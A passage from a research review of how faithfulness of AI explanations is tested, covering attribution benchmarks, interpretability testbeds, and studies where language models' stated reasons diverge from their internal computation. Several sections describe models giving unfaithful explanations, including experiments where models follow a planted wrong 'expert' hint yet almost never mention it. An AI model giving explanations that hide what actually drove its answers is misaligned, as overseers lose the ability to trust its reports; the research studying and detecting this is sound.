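In the additive task, the first term ranges from −100 to 100, while the other three usually add up to less than 10. A model that used only *X*₁ would get about 99% of the labels right. An attribution method that correctly identified *X*₁ as the only feature this model uses would still receive a lower score for omitting *X*₂, *X*₃ and *X*₄.

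Akhavan Rahnama calls this the blame problem. When an explanation scores badly, we can't tell from the test whether the explanation or the model is at fault. An explanation should be true to the model, not to the process that generated the data. The problem also affects a later dataset from OpenXAI, a benchmark for explanation methods. The dataset groups examples into clusters and assigns each cluster its own set of relevant features. In one cluster, the official answer gives no weight to the horizontal axis, but the trained network's nearest decision boundary separates examples along that axis.

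Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) produced the problem deliberately in *AttributionLab*. They trained a network on two images. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle near the top left edge, and the other had a circle in the centre and another circle near the lower right edge. The network classified both images correctly. When shown the central and edge shapes separately, it classified every edge shape correctly but only half of the central ones, no better than guessing. An attribution method that highlighted only the edge shapes would have described this network correctly but failed a test based on the design of the data.

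Two training images are far fewer than any real study would use, so the experiment shows that the problem can happen, not how often it does. But the cause is general, because many models can reach the same accuracy using different information, which the statistician Leo Breiman described in 2001 as the "Rashomon effect". Researchers can test for a particular alternative, as Zhang and colleagues did by separating the shapes, but only if they have thought of it. The same limitation applies to rules taught to language models by fine-tuning.

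*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) shows why a correct rule about an image may not explain a model's decision. The paper presents FLUENT, which explains an image by choosing from a list of logical rules written by experts. For example, a bee is a green metallic sweat bee if it has a green head and thorax and pollen on its hind legs, but no fuzzy body and no dense hair on its hind legs. FLUENT trains one classifier to predict the label and separate classifiers to detect each visual concept. It then picks the rule that best fits all their predictions, taking their error rates into account.

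The main test used artificial images with three classes, 16 concepts and six rules. The data recorded which concepts each image contained, so exactly one rule was correct. Mirhaji and colleagues tried 12 pretrained vision networks, and with the best one FLUENT found the correct rule for 96.7% of 300 test images. With an older network, ResNet-50, FLUENT found the correct rule for 69.7% of images, but the label classifier was right for only 39.0%. So in at least 30.7% of images, FLUENT chose the correct rule while the classifier gave the wrong label. In those cases the rule described the image but could not have been the classifier's reason.

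FLUENT's test therefore belongs at the least certain level. Mirhaji and colleagues acknowledge that the chosen rule does not reconstruct the classifier's reasoning, and they did not rule out that the classifiers relied on image backgrounds. Their second test, on photographs of bees, is even weaker because they assumed that every bee in a group shows the same concepts and did not check what is visible in each photograph.

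### Adding a shortcut to real data

Researchers can limit what a model can use to make its predictions by adding a shortcut to real data. Suppose they take real loan applications, replace the bank's decisions with random ones, and stamp a small mark on every approved application. Nothing else in the applications predicts the random decisions, so a model that predicts them accurately for applications it wasn't trained on must be using the mark. An attribution method that credits income for those predictions is wrong.

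If the researchers keep the bank's real decisions, the model can use both the mark and the applicant's finances, so they have to remove or swap the mark to find out how much it matters. Even if they replace the decisions with coin flips, they can't be sure which part of the mark the model uses. The model might respond to only one corner, in which case a method that highlighted only that corner would be right.

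### Networks with weights set by hand

Another solution is to take the correct answer from the model itself. In a logistic regression, each feature contributes its weight times its value, *w_m* *x_m*. Freedman and Toni used similar products to approximate a language model's choices, but here the regression is the model under test, so no approximation is involved.

Akhavan Rahnama considers this approach more reasonable than using artificial data, because the model can't be the source of an error in the explanation. But the correct answer still depends on a convention. SHAP measures contributions relative to a typical input, so its values can differ from *w_m* *x_m* without being wrong. An attribution method that works on a regression may also fail on the complex models it is meant to explain.

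Zhang and colleagues wanted a network that looked more like a real image classifier but whose workings they knew completely, so they set its weights by hand. The network looks at an image containing several coloured patches and reports which patch colour covers the most pixels. It is built from units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Two formulas are enough to recognise a whole number *N*:

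above_*i*(*x*) = ReLU(ReLU(*x* − *i*) − ReLU(*x* − *i* − 1))

equals_*N*(*x*) = ReLU(above_(*N*−1)(*x*) − above_*N*(*x*))

The first formula gives 1 if *x* is greater than *i* and 0 otherwise. The second gives 1 only if *x* is greater than *N* − 1 but not greater than *N*. To detect a colour, the network applies the second formula to a pixel's red, green and blue values, adds the three results, subtracts 2 and applies another ReLU, which gives 1 only if all three values match. Later layers count the matching pixels. One version of the network had 17 layers and 675,033 parameters.

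In this network, every pixel in a coloured patch matters equally to the result. Pixels of the winning colour count for the answer, and pixels of the other patch colours count against it. Zhang and colleagues scored attribution methods on precision (how much of the attribution fell on relevant pixels) and recall (how fully the method covered those pixels). They combined the two into a score from 0 to 1 and set the pass mark at 0.5.

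| Attribution method | Result |
|---|---|
| DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks | Passed at finding relevant pixels, but failed at separating those that counted for the answer from those that counted against it |
| LIME | Passed with two of the three tools for dividing the image into regions, and failed with the other |
| Integrated gradients and occlusion | Passed when the baseline was the true background colour, and failed when it was black |
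| GradCAM, ExPerturb and IBA | Passed at finding pixels that counted for the answer, the only kind they are designed to find |

The result for integrated gradients and occlusion is striking because the true background was nearly black, with red, green and blue values of 20 out of 255. Many applications use pure black as the default baseline. Nobody knows the right baseline for a real photograph, so a user could not tell which of the two results they had.

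Zhang and colleagues also tested the metrics that researchers use to compare attribution methods when the correct answer is unknown. Insertion adds pixels to an image in order of importance, Deletion removes them in that order, and both track the output. Sensitivity-N removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the change in output matches their combined importance. One version of the network ignored unfamiliar colours, while another reacted to them unpredictably, as a trained network might react to the black squares in a brain scan. The table gives the rank correlation between each metric's ranking of the attribution methods and the true ranking.

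| Network's response to unfamiliar colours | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| None | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

When the network responded unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, Insertion's ranking was almost unrelated to the true one. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.42 even when the network ignored those colours, so unfamiliar colours cannot be Insertion's only problem.

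A method that fails on this network has a definite fault, at least with the settings used. Passing is weaker evidence, because the method could still fail on other networks. Zhang and colleagues tested only image networks and acknowledge that their network does not fully resemble a trained one. They did not test transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

### Transformers compiled from programs

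*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language designed around the operations a transformer can perform. Because researchers know the algorithm as well as the relevant inputs, they can check claims about what happens inside the network. *Tracr* acknowledges that compiling a full language model this way is unlikely ever to be possible.

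Compiled networks also differ greatly from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they never store several internal features in overlapping directions, as trained networks are thought to do. A tool for finding circuits could therefore succeed on compiled networks for reasons that do not apply to trained ones. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by training 86 transformers to reproduce known circuits, 85 from compiled programs and one from earlier research on a language model. The last one completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". It finds the repeated name and raises the scores of all the other names, so the answer is "Mary".

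The training method checks the inside of the network as well as its answers. Applied to the parallel loan program, it would work roughly like this:

1. Assign one part of the network to the income check and another to the guarantor check.
2. Run the program and the network on two applicants. In both, replace the result of the guarantor check for the first applicant with the result for the second.
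3. Penalise the network if its answer differs from the program's.
4. Swap activations in parts of the network that have no assigned job, and penalise any change to the correct answer.

An earlier method lacked the last step, and Gupta and colleagues found that networks trained with it sometimes used unassigned parts to help compute the answer. With the stricter method, they trained their 16 main models until the networks passed both kinds of swap on every validation example. Relying on these tests gives slightly less certainty than compiling the weights, but the resulting weights look much more like those of an ordinary trained network.

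Gupta and colleagues used these models to compare five ways of finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them one at a time, clearly beat a method that learns which parts of the network to keep. Plain attribution patching did poorly, but a version that averages gradients along a path between the two inputs, instead of taking the gradient at one point, came close to ACDC. These results support earlier doubts about attribution patching's linear approximation, at least in small networks that each perform one task.

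Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to recover the original program from the weights of a compiled transformer. It reproduced more than 30% of the test programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the originals. They count functional equivalence as success, but by that standard the sequential loan program would be a valid reconstruction of the parallel one.

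*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) extends *InterpBench*, which was not suited to testing explanations in words, by adding descriptions of what 163 components do in 84 circuits. Researchers can use these descriptions to mark explanations written by language-model agents. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports an attempt to add 30 more models with known circuits, which produced eight. In 21 cases, the trained transformer did not reproduce its program's behaviour on new inputs, and one other program took too long to compile.

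### Testing metrics for explanations in words

A hand-built colour counter cannot write explanations, so it cannot be used to test faithfulness metrics on the explanations that language models give. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested metrics on ordinary language models by changing facts the models relied on. They made two versions of the same model that should give the same answer for different reasons. For example, if one version is changed to treat Rihanna as a researcher and the other to treat her as a lawyer, both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" should be faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second.

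| Task | Question | First version's fact | Second version's fact | Both answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Is Rihanna a singer? | She is a researcher | She is a lawyer | No |
| Object counting | How many of apple, dog and grape are fruit? | Apple is a fruit and dog is an animal | Dog is a fruit and apple is an animal | 2 |
| Multi-step reasoning | Does Baldwin have more children than Eastwood, who has seven? | Baldwin has four | Baldwin has three | No |
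| Analogy | Athens is to Greece like Paris is to which country? | The capital of France is Paris | The capital of France is Lyon | France |

In the main experiments, the "edit" was a sentence in the prompt with the new fact and an instruction to use it. Zaman and Srivastava also tried MEMIT, which changes the model's weights. They wrote most of the explanations themselves, or generated them automatically, to make sure each one mentioned the edited fact.

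They tested six metrics. Simulatability measures whether an explanation helps a smaller model predict the answer. CC-SHAP compares which parts of the input influenced the answer with which parts influenced the explanation. The other four alter an explanation that comes before the answer, and measure how much the probability of the model's original answer falls:

- Early Answering cuts the explanation short.
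- Filler Tokens replaces every character with dots.
- Adding Mistakes changes a word so that the explanation no longer makes sense.
- Paraphrasing rewords the explanation. Here a smaller fall counts as more faithful, because the meaning should stay the same.

A metric's result counted as correct if it gave the faithful explanation a higher score than the unfaithful one. Ties counted as half correct, so guessing would score 50%. Each cell below gives the result for Qwen-2.5-7B, then for Gemma-2-9B.

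| Metric | Fact-checking | Object counting | Multi-step reasoning | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | 50%, 51% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 51% | 50%, 50% |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after answer | 55%, 54% | 55%, 47% | 44%, 66% | 35%, 90% |
| CC-SHAP, explanation before answer | 56%, 60% | 54%, 51% | 44%, 49% | 32%, 94% |
| Early Answering | 76%, 84% | 57%, 72% | 47%, 44% | 53%, 86% |
| Filler Tokens | 83%, 89% | 63%, 84% | 68%, 59% | 56%, 81% |
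| Adding Mistakes | 53%, 43% | 61%, 58% | 54%, 40% | 59%, 64% |
| Paraphrasing | 56%, 53% | 43%, 39% | 45%, 53% | 54%, 43% |

Filler Tokens did best overall and was the only metric to beat chance significantly on every task with both models. However, the analogy results are unreliable. Zaman and Srivastava checked the edits by measuring whether the faithful explanation was more predictable to each edited model than the unfaithful one. It almost always was in fact-checking, but less than half the time in the analogy task, probably because the models had already learned the real capitals.

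The success of Filler Tokens also depended on the setup. With MEMIT edits to Qwen, it scored 50% on both fact-checking and object counting. The edits often failed in fact-checking, which could explain the drop there, but in object counting they worked better than putting facts in the prompt. When Qwen wrote its own explanations, Filler Tokens scored between 49% and 53% on all four tasks. Zaman and Srivastava compared the metrics as a group and found no significant difference between the explanations they wrote and Qwen's, and a significant difference between editing methods only in fact-checking. But Filler Tokens, the best metric, lost most of its advantage in the conditions closest to ordinary use, where a model relies on what it has learned and writes its own explanations.

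Small scoring choices also affected the results. In a first version of the study from February 2025, Zaman and Srivastava concluded that all the metrics often failed to beat chance. That version gave no credit for ties and counted any change in the answer's probability, even a rise, as a sign of faithfulness. Under those rules, Filler Tokens scored 28% on fact-checking with Gemma, compared with 89% in the published version. The new probability rule is easier to defend, since an explanation that made the model less confident in its answer poorly explains why it gave that answer. Still, a metric whose result can reverse so easily needs testing before use.

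The original versions of these metrics recorded only whether the answer changed, which discarded most of the useful information. Filler Tokens scored 50% on fact-checking with Qwen this way, compared with 83% when it measured the change in probability. Larger models did not consistently improve the scores. In object counting, Filler Tokens rose from 66% on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to 90% on one with 72 billion, while Paraphrasing fell from 39% to 14%, meaning it usually ranked the wrong explanation higher.

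The design cannot test metrics that edit the input and ask the model for a new explanation, because this breaks the link between each explanation and the model it was written for. The labels "faithful" and "unfaithful" also rest on the assumption that each model used the fact it was given. A model given the fact that Rihanna is a researcher might answer "no" for some other reason. If the model assigns a high probability to the matching explanation, that shows only that it had taken in the fact, not that it used the fact to answer.

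## Looking for the stated reason in the model's activations

Researchers can also look for a model's stated reason in its activations. Suppose a loan model approves an application and explains that the applicant's income was high. Researchers can check whether the same activations drive both the approval and the explanation. Alternatively, they can check whether the network represents high income and whether that representation affects the decision.

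### Comparing the activations behind the answer and the explanation

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, introduced a metric called Causal Faithfulness, which applies activation patching to the answer and then to the explanation. On the loan model, it would work like this:

1. Run the model on the original application and save its activations, answer and explanation.
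2. Change the income from "high" to "low", so that the model should decline the loan, and measure how probable the original answer is now.
3. Run the changed application again, but restore the original activation at one token and one layer. Measure how much this raises the probability of the original answer.
4. Repeat for every layer and for every token from the edit onwards. The results form a map of the places that matter for the answer.
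5. Make a map for the explanation in the same way, averaging over its tokens.

The score is the cosine similarity of the two maps. If *A* and *E* are the values in the answer map and the explanation map at each token and layer, then

Causal Faithfulness = Σ *A* *E* / (√Σ *A*² × √Σ *E*²)

A score of 1 means the maps have the same pattern, 0 means the patterns are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite. Doubling every value in one map does not change the score, so it compares where the effects occur and not how large they are.

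Yeo and colleagues tested three sizes of Google's Gemma-2 model. For each size they used a base version and a chat version further trained to follow instructions. The tasks were answering common-sense questions (CoS-E), judging whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI), and spotting statements that defy common sense (ComVE), with 100 examples of each.

| Model | CoS-E, base / chat | e-SNLI, base / chat | ComVE, base / chat |
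|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.13 / 0.25 | 0.08 / 0.11 | −0.06 / 0.44 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.18 / 0.39 | 0.26 / 0.41 | 0.24 / 0.40 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.34 / 0.37 | 0.34 / 0.39 | 0.39 / 0.51 |

The chat version scored higher every time. Yeo and colleagues conclude that chat training makes explanations more faithful. But they gave the base models three worked examples in the prompt and the chat models none, which could explain some of the difference.

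A false explanation can score high because the score doesn't depend on what the explanation means. One e-SNLI question described two girls hanging tinsel in a room with blue curtains, and asked whether it follows that they are in a room with red curtains. A Gemma-2 model correctly answered no, but explained that the sentence was about the girls and the tree and gave no information about the colour of the curtains. This explanation scored 0.74, even though the sentence does give the colour and changing "blue" to "red" would reverse the correct answer.

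The design also guarantees some overlap between the maps. Every difference between the two runs starts at the edited words, so restoring those words at an early layer will tend to bring back both the answer and the explanation. Both outputs also rely on parts of the network that read the question and produce grammatical English. A null control, such as a map for an unrelated sentence written in response to the same question, would show how much similarity to expect from these shared parts, but Yeo and colleagues don't report one. (Later researchers compared the circuits behind decisions and self-reports in models with trained-in preferences, where they knew what an accurate report would contain.)

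An accurate explanation could also score badly, because a model might make its decision in early layers and report it using later ones, which would give two different maps. Consistent with this, similarity was usually lower when the researchers compared only layers than when they compared only tokens. On ComVE, for example, the largest chat model scored 0.46 by layer and 0.61 by token.

CC-SHAP, which compares SHAP values for the answer with those for the explanation, gave very different results from Causal Faithfulness on the same models. On CoS-E, the 9B and 27B chat models scored 0.89 and 0.15 on CC-SHAP, but 0.39 and 0.37 on Causal Faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that faithfulness measures make different assumptions and may measure different aspects of faithfulness.

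Yeo and colleagues blame SHAP for the disagreement, because it feeds the model unnatural combinations of words. On ComVE, patching gave the words the researchers had changed more weight than the other words in nearly 95% of cases, and SHAP often did not. But patching measures recovery from a change to those same words, so the comparison favours patching.

### Searching the activations for a named concept

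The tinsel example shows why a test needs to take account of what an explanation means. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, propose a method with three steps:

1. A helper model reads the explanation and extracts the concepts it gives as reasons.
2. An interpretability method gives each concept *c* an internal score *I*(*c*), which is positive if the concept is present in the relevant activations or, in another version, if it influences the output.
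3. The faithfulness of the explanation is the share of its *p* concepts with a positive score: *F* = (1/*p*) Σ **1**[*I*(*c*) > 0], where **1**[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not.

An explanation that names three concepts, two of them with positive scores, has a faithfulness of 0.67.

Bhan and colleagues first applied the method to questions that take two steps to answer. One example asks for the home country of the director of the film *Persona*. The first step is to identify the director, Ingmar Bergman, whom the question doesn't name, and the second is to identify his country, Sweden. If a model answers "Sweden" and explains that Bergman directed *Persona* and was Swedish, the helper model extracts "Ingmar Bergman" from the explanation. The researchers then look for a representation of him in the answering model's activations at the last token of "Persona".

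The researchers read those activations with Patchscopes, which turns an activation into words. It substitutes the activation for a placeholder token in a separate prompt containing the question "What is the following?", and the model writes a short description. For the Gemma models, the researchers took activations from seven fairly early layers and inserted each one at two layers, giving 14 descriptions. The explanation scores 1 if any description mentions Ingmar Bergman and 0 otherwise.

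They tested four models, sampling 1,500 right and 1,500 wrong answers from each. In this table, the "link" is the correct intermediate fact, such as Bergman in the *Persona* question.

| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-27B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 7.1% | 16.6% | 22.3% | 21.2% |
| Explanation faithful, right answers | 48.4% | 60.8% | 68.8% | 51.1% |
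| Explanation faithful, wrong answers | 57.6% | 55.0% | 60.2% | 32.6% |
| Explanation names the link, right answers | 58.0% | 74.0% | 77.8% | 70.2% |
| Activations contain the link, right answers | 48.3% | 58.5% | 64.9% | 52.9% |

Explanations of right answers were more faithful than explanations of wrong ones for every model except the smallest. For between 15% and 20% of right answers, the explanation named the correct link but Patchscopes had not found it in the activations. Bhan and colleagues call these cases "explainer parrots" because they think the model produced the expected explanation without reasoning that way.

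When a model was asked for the father of Carol Chomsky's spouse, it correctly answered William Chomsky but explained that her husband was Morris Halle. Descriptions of its activations mentioned her actual husband, Noam Chomsky, so comparing them with the explanation reveals the mismatch. A test that inserts "the spouse of" into the question and checks whether the explanation mentions a spouse would have accepted this explanation.

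### What a search for concepts can get wrong

As with a probe, finding Bergman in the activations doesn't show that the model used him to reach "Sweden". In about 42% of the cases where the Gemma models answered wrongly, their explanation named the correct link and Patchscopes detected it, so a model can represent the right intermediate fact and still give the wrong answer.

With Patchscopes, the concept may also come from the model that describes the activation. That model has learned who directed *Persona*, so it could write "a film by Ingmar Bergman" from an activation that represents only the film's title. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that on some tasks, descriptions decoded from activations seem to add no information beyond the input text.

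The opposite error is also possible, because the search looks for a particular name at one token position in a few layers. In the Chomsky case, descriptions from some layers named Noam Chomsky, but others mentioned only generative grammar or the human capacity for language. A search limited to those other layers would not have found his name.

Results on a harder dataset, Socrates, suggest that such misses may be common. Socrates is designed to prevent models from jumping straight from the first fact to the answer, so a model that answers correctly should usually have worked out the link. When Gemma-2-27B was right, its explanation named the correct link 72.8% of the time, but Patchscopes found the link only 36.4% of the time, and 27.3% of the explanations counted as faithful. The model answered only 3.4% of the questions correctly, so some of these answers may have been lucky guesses. If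 they were not, Patchscopes missed the link in most cases, and many explanations that named a link it didn't find may have described the model's reasoning accurately.

The helper model can make mistakes too. It probably knows that Bergman directed *Persona*, so it might extract his name from an explanation that never mentions him. To discourage this, Bhan and colleagues told it to rely only on the text and gave it an example containing the false statement that Emmanuel Macron is the president of Italy. The helper was 99.5% accurate when the text spelled out both steps, but real explanations are often less complete. In one case a model correctly answered "Germany" without mentioning any link. The method scored the explanation as unfaithful and categorized it as "deceptiveness or hallucination", although the model had only left the link out. A different helper model produced similar scores,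 with correlations of 0.87 to 0.91.

Despite these problems, the scores do seem to carry information about how the models behave. Bhan and colleagues took questions that a model had answered wrongly and told it the missing link, such as who directed the film. This hint should help more if the explanation had named the wrong director than if it had named the right one, and this difference should be larger for faithful explanations than for unfaithful ones. It was larger for all three Gemma models. The researchers ran three checks of this kind on three models, and eight of the nine results went in the expected direction, though they give no margins of error. On 352 questions to which they could also apply older measures based on edited inputs or attribution scores, NeuroFaith did best in six of nine comparisons.

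### Erasing a named concept

Bhan and colleagues erased concepts from models to test whether the models use them. The models sorted news articles by topic (AGNews) and contract clauses by type (Ledgar). The researchers started with a list of concepts for each task, such as "financial markets" or "notice periods", and labels showing which texts contained them. The average activation for texts with a concept, minus the average for texts without it, gives a direction *d* that represents the concept.

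They then erased the concept gradually by replacing each activation *h* with *h* − *λd* and raising *λ* from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They measured the probability *p* of the model's original prediction at each step, then fitted the line *p* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*λ* to the results. They used the slope *β*₁ as the concept's importance, and set it to zero if it was not statistically significant.

| Model | News, right / wrong predictions | Contracts, right / wrong predictions |
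|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 54.6% / 65.1% | 58.9% / 40.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.0% / 92.3% | 56.0% / 58.3% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 74.0% / 72.4% | 53.0% / 31.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.6% / 84.1% | 94.8% / 84.4% |

The average faithfulness percentages in the table are hard to interpret because of how importance is defined. Erasing a concept that supports a prediction should lower the prediction's probability, which gives a negative slope, but the formula counts a concept as faithful if its slope is positive. Bhan and colleagues may have reversed the sign in their calculations without mentioning it. If they didn't reverse it, explanations score higher for naming concepts that worked against the prediction.

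The score also doesn't measure the size of the effect. The 11 points on each line come from the same text and the same model, so a tiny but steady change in probability would count as significant. Erasing one concept can also disturb others. The news concepts included "global politics", "international relations" and "foreign affairs", whose directions probably overlap, so a concept the model doesn't use could appear important because it resembles one the model does use.

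This version can also miss reasons. The helper model was limited to concepts on the list, so any other reason an explanation gave had no effect on the score. The researchers also left out texts containing concepts they couldn't reliably detect in the activations.

### Steering explanations towards faithfulness

Bhan and colleagues also looked for a direction in the activations that separates faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. They trained probes on their own faithfulness labels and got F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 61.1% to 74.5%. The probe for two-step questions did not always work on other tasks. On Gemma-2-27B, its F1 score was 61.3% for news but 36.1% for contracts, and its direction pointed partly away from that of the contracts probe. The probes may therefore have learned something specific to each task.

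Adding the "faithful" direction to the activations made 8.7% to 11.1% of unfaithful explanations of two-step answers faithful. In the Chomsky case, the new explanation named Noam Chomsky. Success depended heavily on what Patchscopes had found before the intervention. When Patchscopes had found the correct link but the explanation had named something else or nothing, steering worked 40% to 58% of the time if the model's answer was right and 20% to 38% of the time if it was wrong. For explainer parrots, whose explanations already named the right link, steering worked in 2% of cases or fewer. Steering can therefore bring an explanation into line with something the decoder already detects.

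### Stated topic weights in economic forecasts

A single named concept doesn't show how much each reason mattered. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-2-9B to weight its reasons and compared those weights with ones calculated from its internal features. They gave the model *Wall Street Journal* articles and asked whether each would raise or lower 14 economic quantities, such as employment or the S&P 500 share index.

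They read the activations with a sparse autoencoder that has 131,072 internal features. To find the relevant ones, they had a GPT model write short phrases about 46 economic topics, such as inflation and leverage, and recorded which internal features responded most strongly and selectively to each topic. This left 7,278. They then measured how much each internal feature contributed to a forecast. If *z* is its activation at one token and *ℓ* = log [*p*(increase) / *p*(decrease)] is the model's leaning, then

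contribution = Σ *z* × (∂*ℓ*/∂*z*), summed over the tokens of the article.

This is a linear approximation, like attribution patching. Adding up the contributions within a topic gives the topic's internal weight.

To get the stated weights, Chen and colleagues listed the topics in a separate prompt and had the model choose the relevant ones and divide 100 points between them. They averaged both sets of weights over articles from 2000 to 2021 and calculated the correlation across the 46 topics for each forecast. The two sets agreed substantially for some forecasts, but the correlation was not statistically significant for four of the 14: state and local government spending, residential investment, the three-month Treasury bill rate and the rate on top-rated corporate bonds.

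The abstract calls this a "stark disconnect", but the body of the paper reports partial agreement and calls even that remarkable. A statistically significant correlation could still be weak. With 46 topics, a correlation of about 0.3 is significant at the usual 5% level, yet it means one set of weights accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the other.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers averaged the internal weights. Contributions can be positive or negative, and the researchers averaged them over each month's articles before taking absolute values. A topic that pushed the forecast up in half of the articles and down equally in the other half would get a weight of zero, even if it affected every forecast. Stated weights are always positive, so they can't cancel out.

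The internal weights also cover only part of what the model might have used. They come from one layer, and none of the 46 topics is an article's tone, though tone can change this model's answers considerably. In another experiment with company news, Chen and colleagues strengthened or weakened a single internal feature for positive sentiment, and the share of items the model classified as good news ranged from 58.4% to 77.4%. If tone also drove the economic forecasts, neither the stated nor the internal weights would show it.

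Agreement is also imperfect evidence, because the two sets of weights come from different prompts and the correlations use long-run averages. A model could produce sensible average weights from general information about which topics usually matter for employment, without describing any particular forecast. The same doubt applied to the models that recommended financial advisors.

### Detecting unfaithful reasoning text from circuits

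Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can be many sentences long. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, trained a detector that compares each written sentence with the computation that took place as the model produced it. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. The detector works in four stages:

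1. In each sentence, pick out a few informative tokens. These are tokens where the model was uncertain what to write and where a different choice would have changed the rest of the sentence or what followed.
2. Trace a circuit for those tokens, meaning a graph of the internal features that contributed to them and the connections between those features. A small neural network turns each graph into a list of numbers.
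3. Represent the written sentence by the average of its activations at layer 15.
4. Link the sentences into two graphs, one built from the circuits and one from the written text, and measure the distance between them. A large distance indicates unfaithful reasoning.

The detector learned from reasoning texts that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful. Training reduced the distance for faithful texts and increased it for unfaithful ones. Shen and colleagues compared the detector's results with those of a language model that judged the texts using a detailed marking guide.

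| Dataset | Circuit detector, accuracy / F1 | Language-model judge, accuracy / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic (LogicQA) | 69.0% / 60.8% | 52.9% / 59.4% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 78.0% / 71.5% | 61.1% / 67.3% |
| Algebra (AQuA) | 77.0% / 72.8% | 73.7% / 70.3% |
| Biomedicine (HLE-Bio) | 78.0% / 79.7% | 70.2% / 69.2% |

On every dataset, the detector had the highest accuracy and F1 score of the methods tested, though its lead in F1 was sometimes small. Early Answering, which cuts the reasoning short and checks whether the answer changes, had an accuracy between 35% and 72%. Removing the network that encodes the circuits lowered the detector's accuracy by 10 percentage points on average, so the circuits seem to contribute useful information. A detector trained on one dataset sometimes worked well on another, but transfer to and from algebra was poor.

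The type of mismatch depended on the kind of unfaithfulness. When a text justified an answer the model had already chosen, the mismatch was mainly between individual sentences and their circuits. When the steps did not really connect to one another or to the answer, it was mainly in the links between sentences.

These results depend on the human labels. The annotators judged the reasoning by criteria they could apply to the text, so Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human ratings of faithfulness applies. Because training adjusted the distance to fit the labels, the detector's accuracy measures how well it predicts the annotators' judgments. If an unfaithful text read well enough to fool the annotators, they would label it wrongly, and the detector would learn to accept others like it.

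The circuits also explain how the model chose words within each sentence, not how it reached its final answer. Much of that computation would be the same for any fluent text on the subject. If the model chose an answer while reading the question and then wrote a derivation for it, the circuits for each sentence could closely match the written steps even though the derivation had no effect on the answer.

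## Controls that separate a represented fact from a used one

Suppose a bank has shown, by editing an application, that high income caused its loan model to approve the loan. When the model explains the approval, its activations will almost certainly represent the income, because the application is still in the prompt. The explanation may use that representation, or only the fact that the answer was "approve".

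Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, examines three findings that researchers often treat as evidence that an explanation draws on the true cause. Each also has a reading in which the cause plays no part, and a null control can test that reading. For the loan model, they would be:

| Finding | Rival reading | Null control |
|---|---|---|
| A few parts of the network carry most of income's effect on the explanation | Those parts matter for writing any fluent text | Test other parts that matter just as much for text in general |
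| Moving activations from the decision run into the explanation run changes the explanation | Any foreign activations would disturb it | Move activations from a run with a different income |
| A probe recovers the income from the activations | The income is represented but not used | Edit the activations along a direction fitted to scrambled income labels |

Only the part of the effect that exceeds the null control's effect is evidence that the explanation uses income. The first problem also affects comparisons of the circuits behind decisions with those behind self-reports, including in models with trained-in preferences. The third problem affects concept searches such as NeuroFaith.

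### Planting a cause

These controls are easiest to apply when researchers know the true cause, so Eftekharizadeh added one to the prompts. The experiment used 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. A sentence before each question claimed that a domain expert had concluded that the answer was (X), where X was always a wrong option. The models also answered every question without this sentence, which shows how much the claim influenced them. They then explained their answers by continuing the text "Why did you choose (X)? Because".

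| Model | Rise in answers naming the expert's option | Explanations that mention the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 percentage points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 percentage points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 percentage points | 6.43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (added later) | 29.7 percentage points | 1.37% |

Without the sentence about the expert, the three main models chose the expert's option about 22% of the time. With it, they chose that option far more often but rarely mentioned the expert in their explanations. Eftekharizadeh stopped each explanation after 48 tokens, so some might have mentioned the expert later. A search of all 8,464 explanations found eight mentions that the automatic count had missed, seven of which broke off just before the word for the expert.

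When the model's explanation doesn't mention the expert's opinion, the model may have ignored that opinion while explaining its answer, or used it without naming it. The text could be the same either way, so Eftekharizadeh examined the network's internals.

In these internal tests, the answer to be explained was always X. Eftekharizadeh compared runs where the expert recommended X with runs where the expert recommended another wrong option, X′. The main readout was the model's prediction for the first word of its explanation, scaled so that 0 means an intervention had no effect and 1 means it moved the prediction as far as changing the expert's recommendation did.

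### Three internal tests

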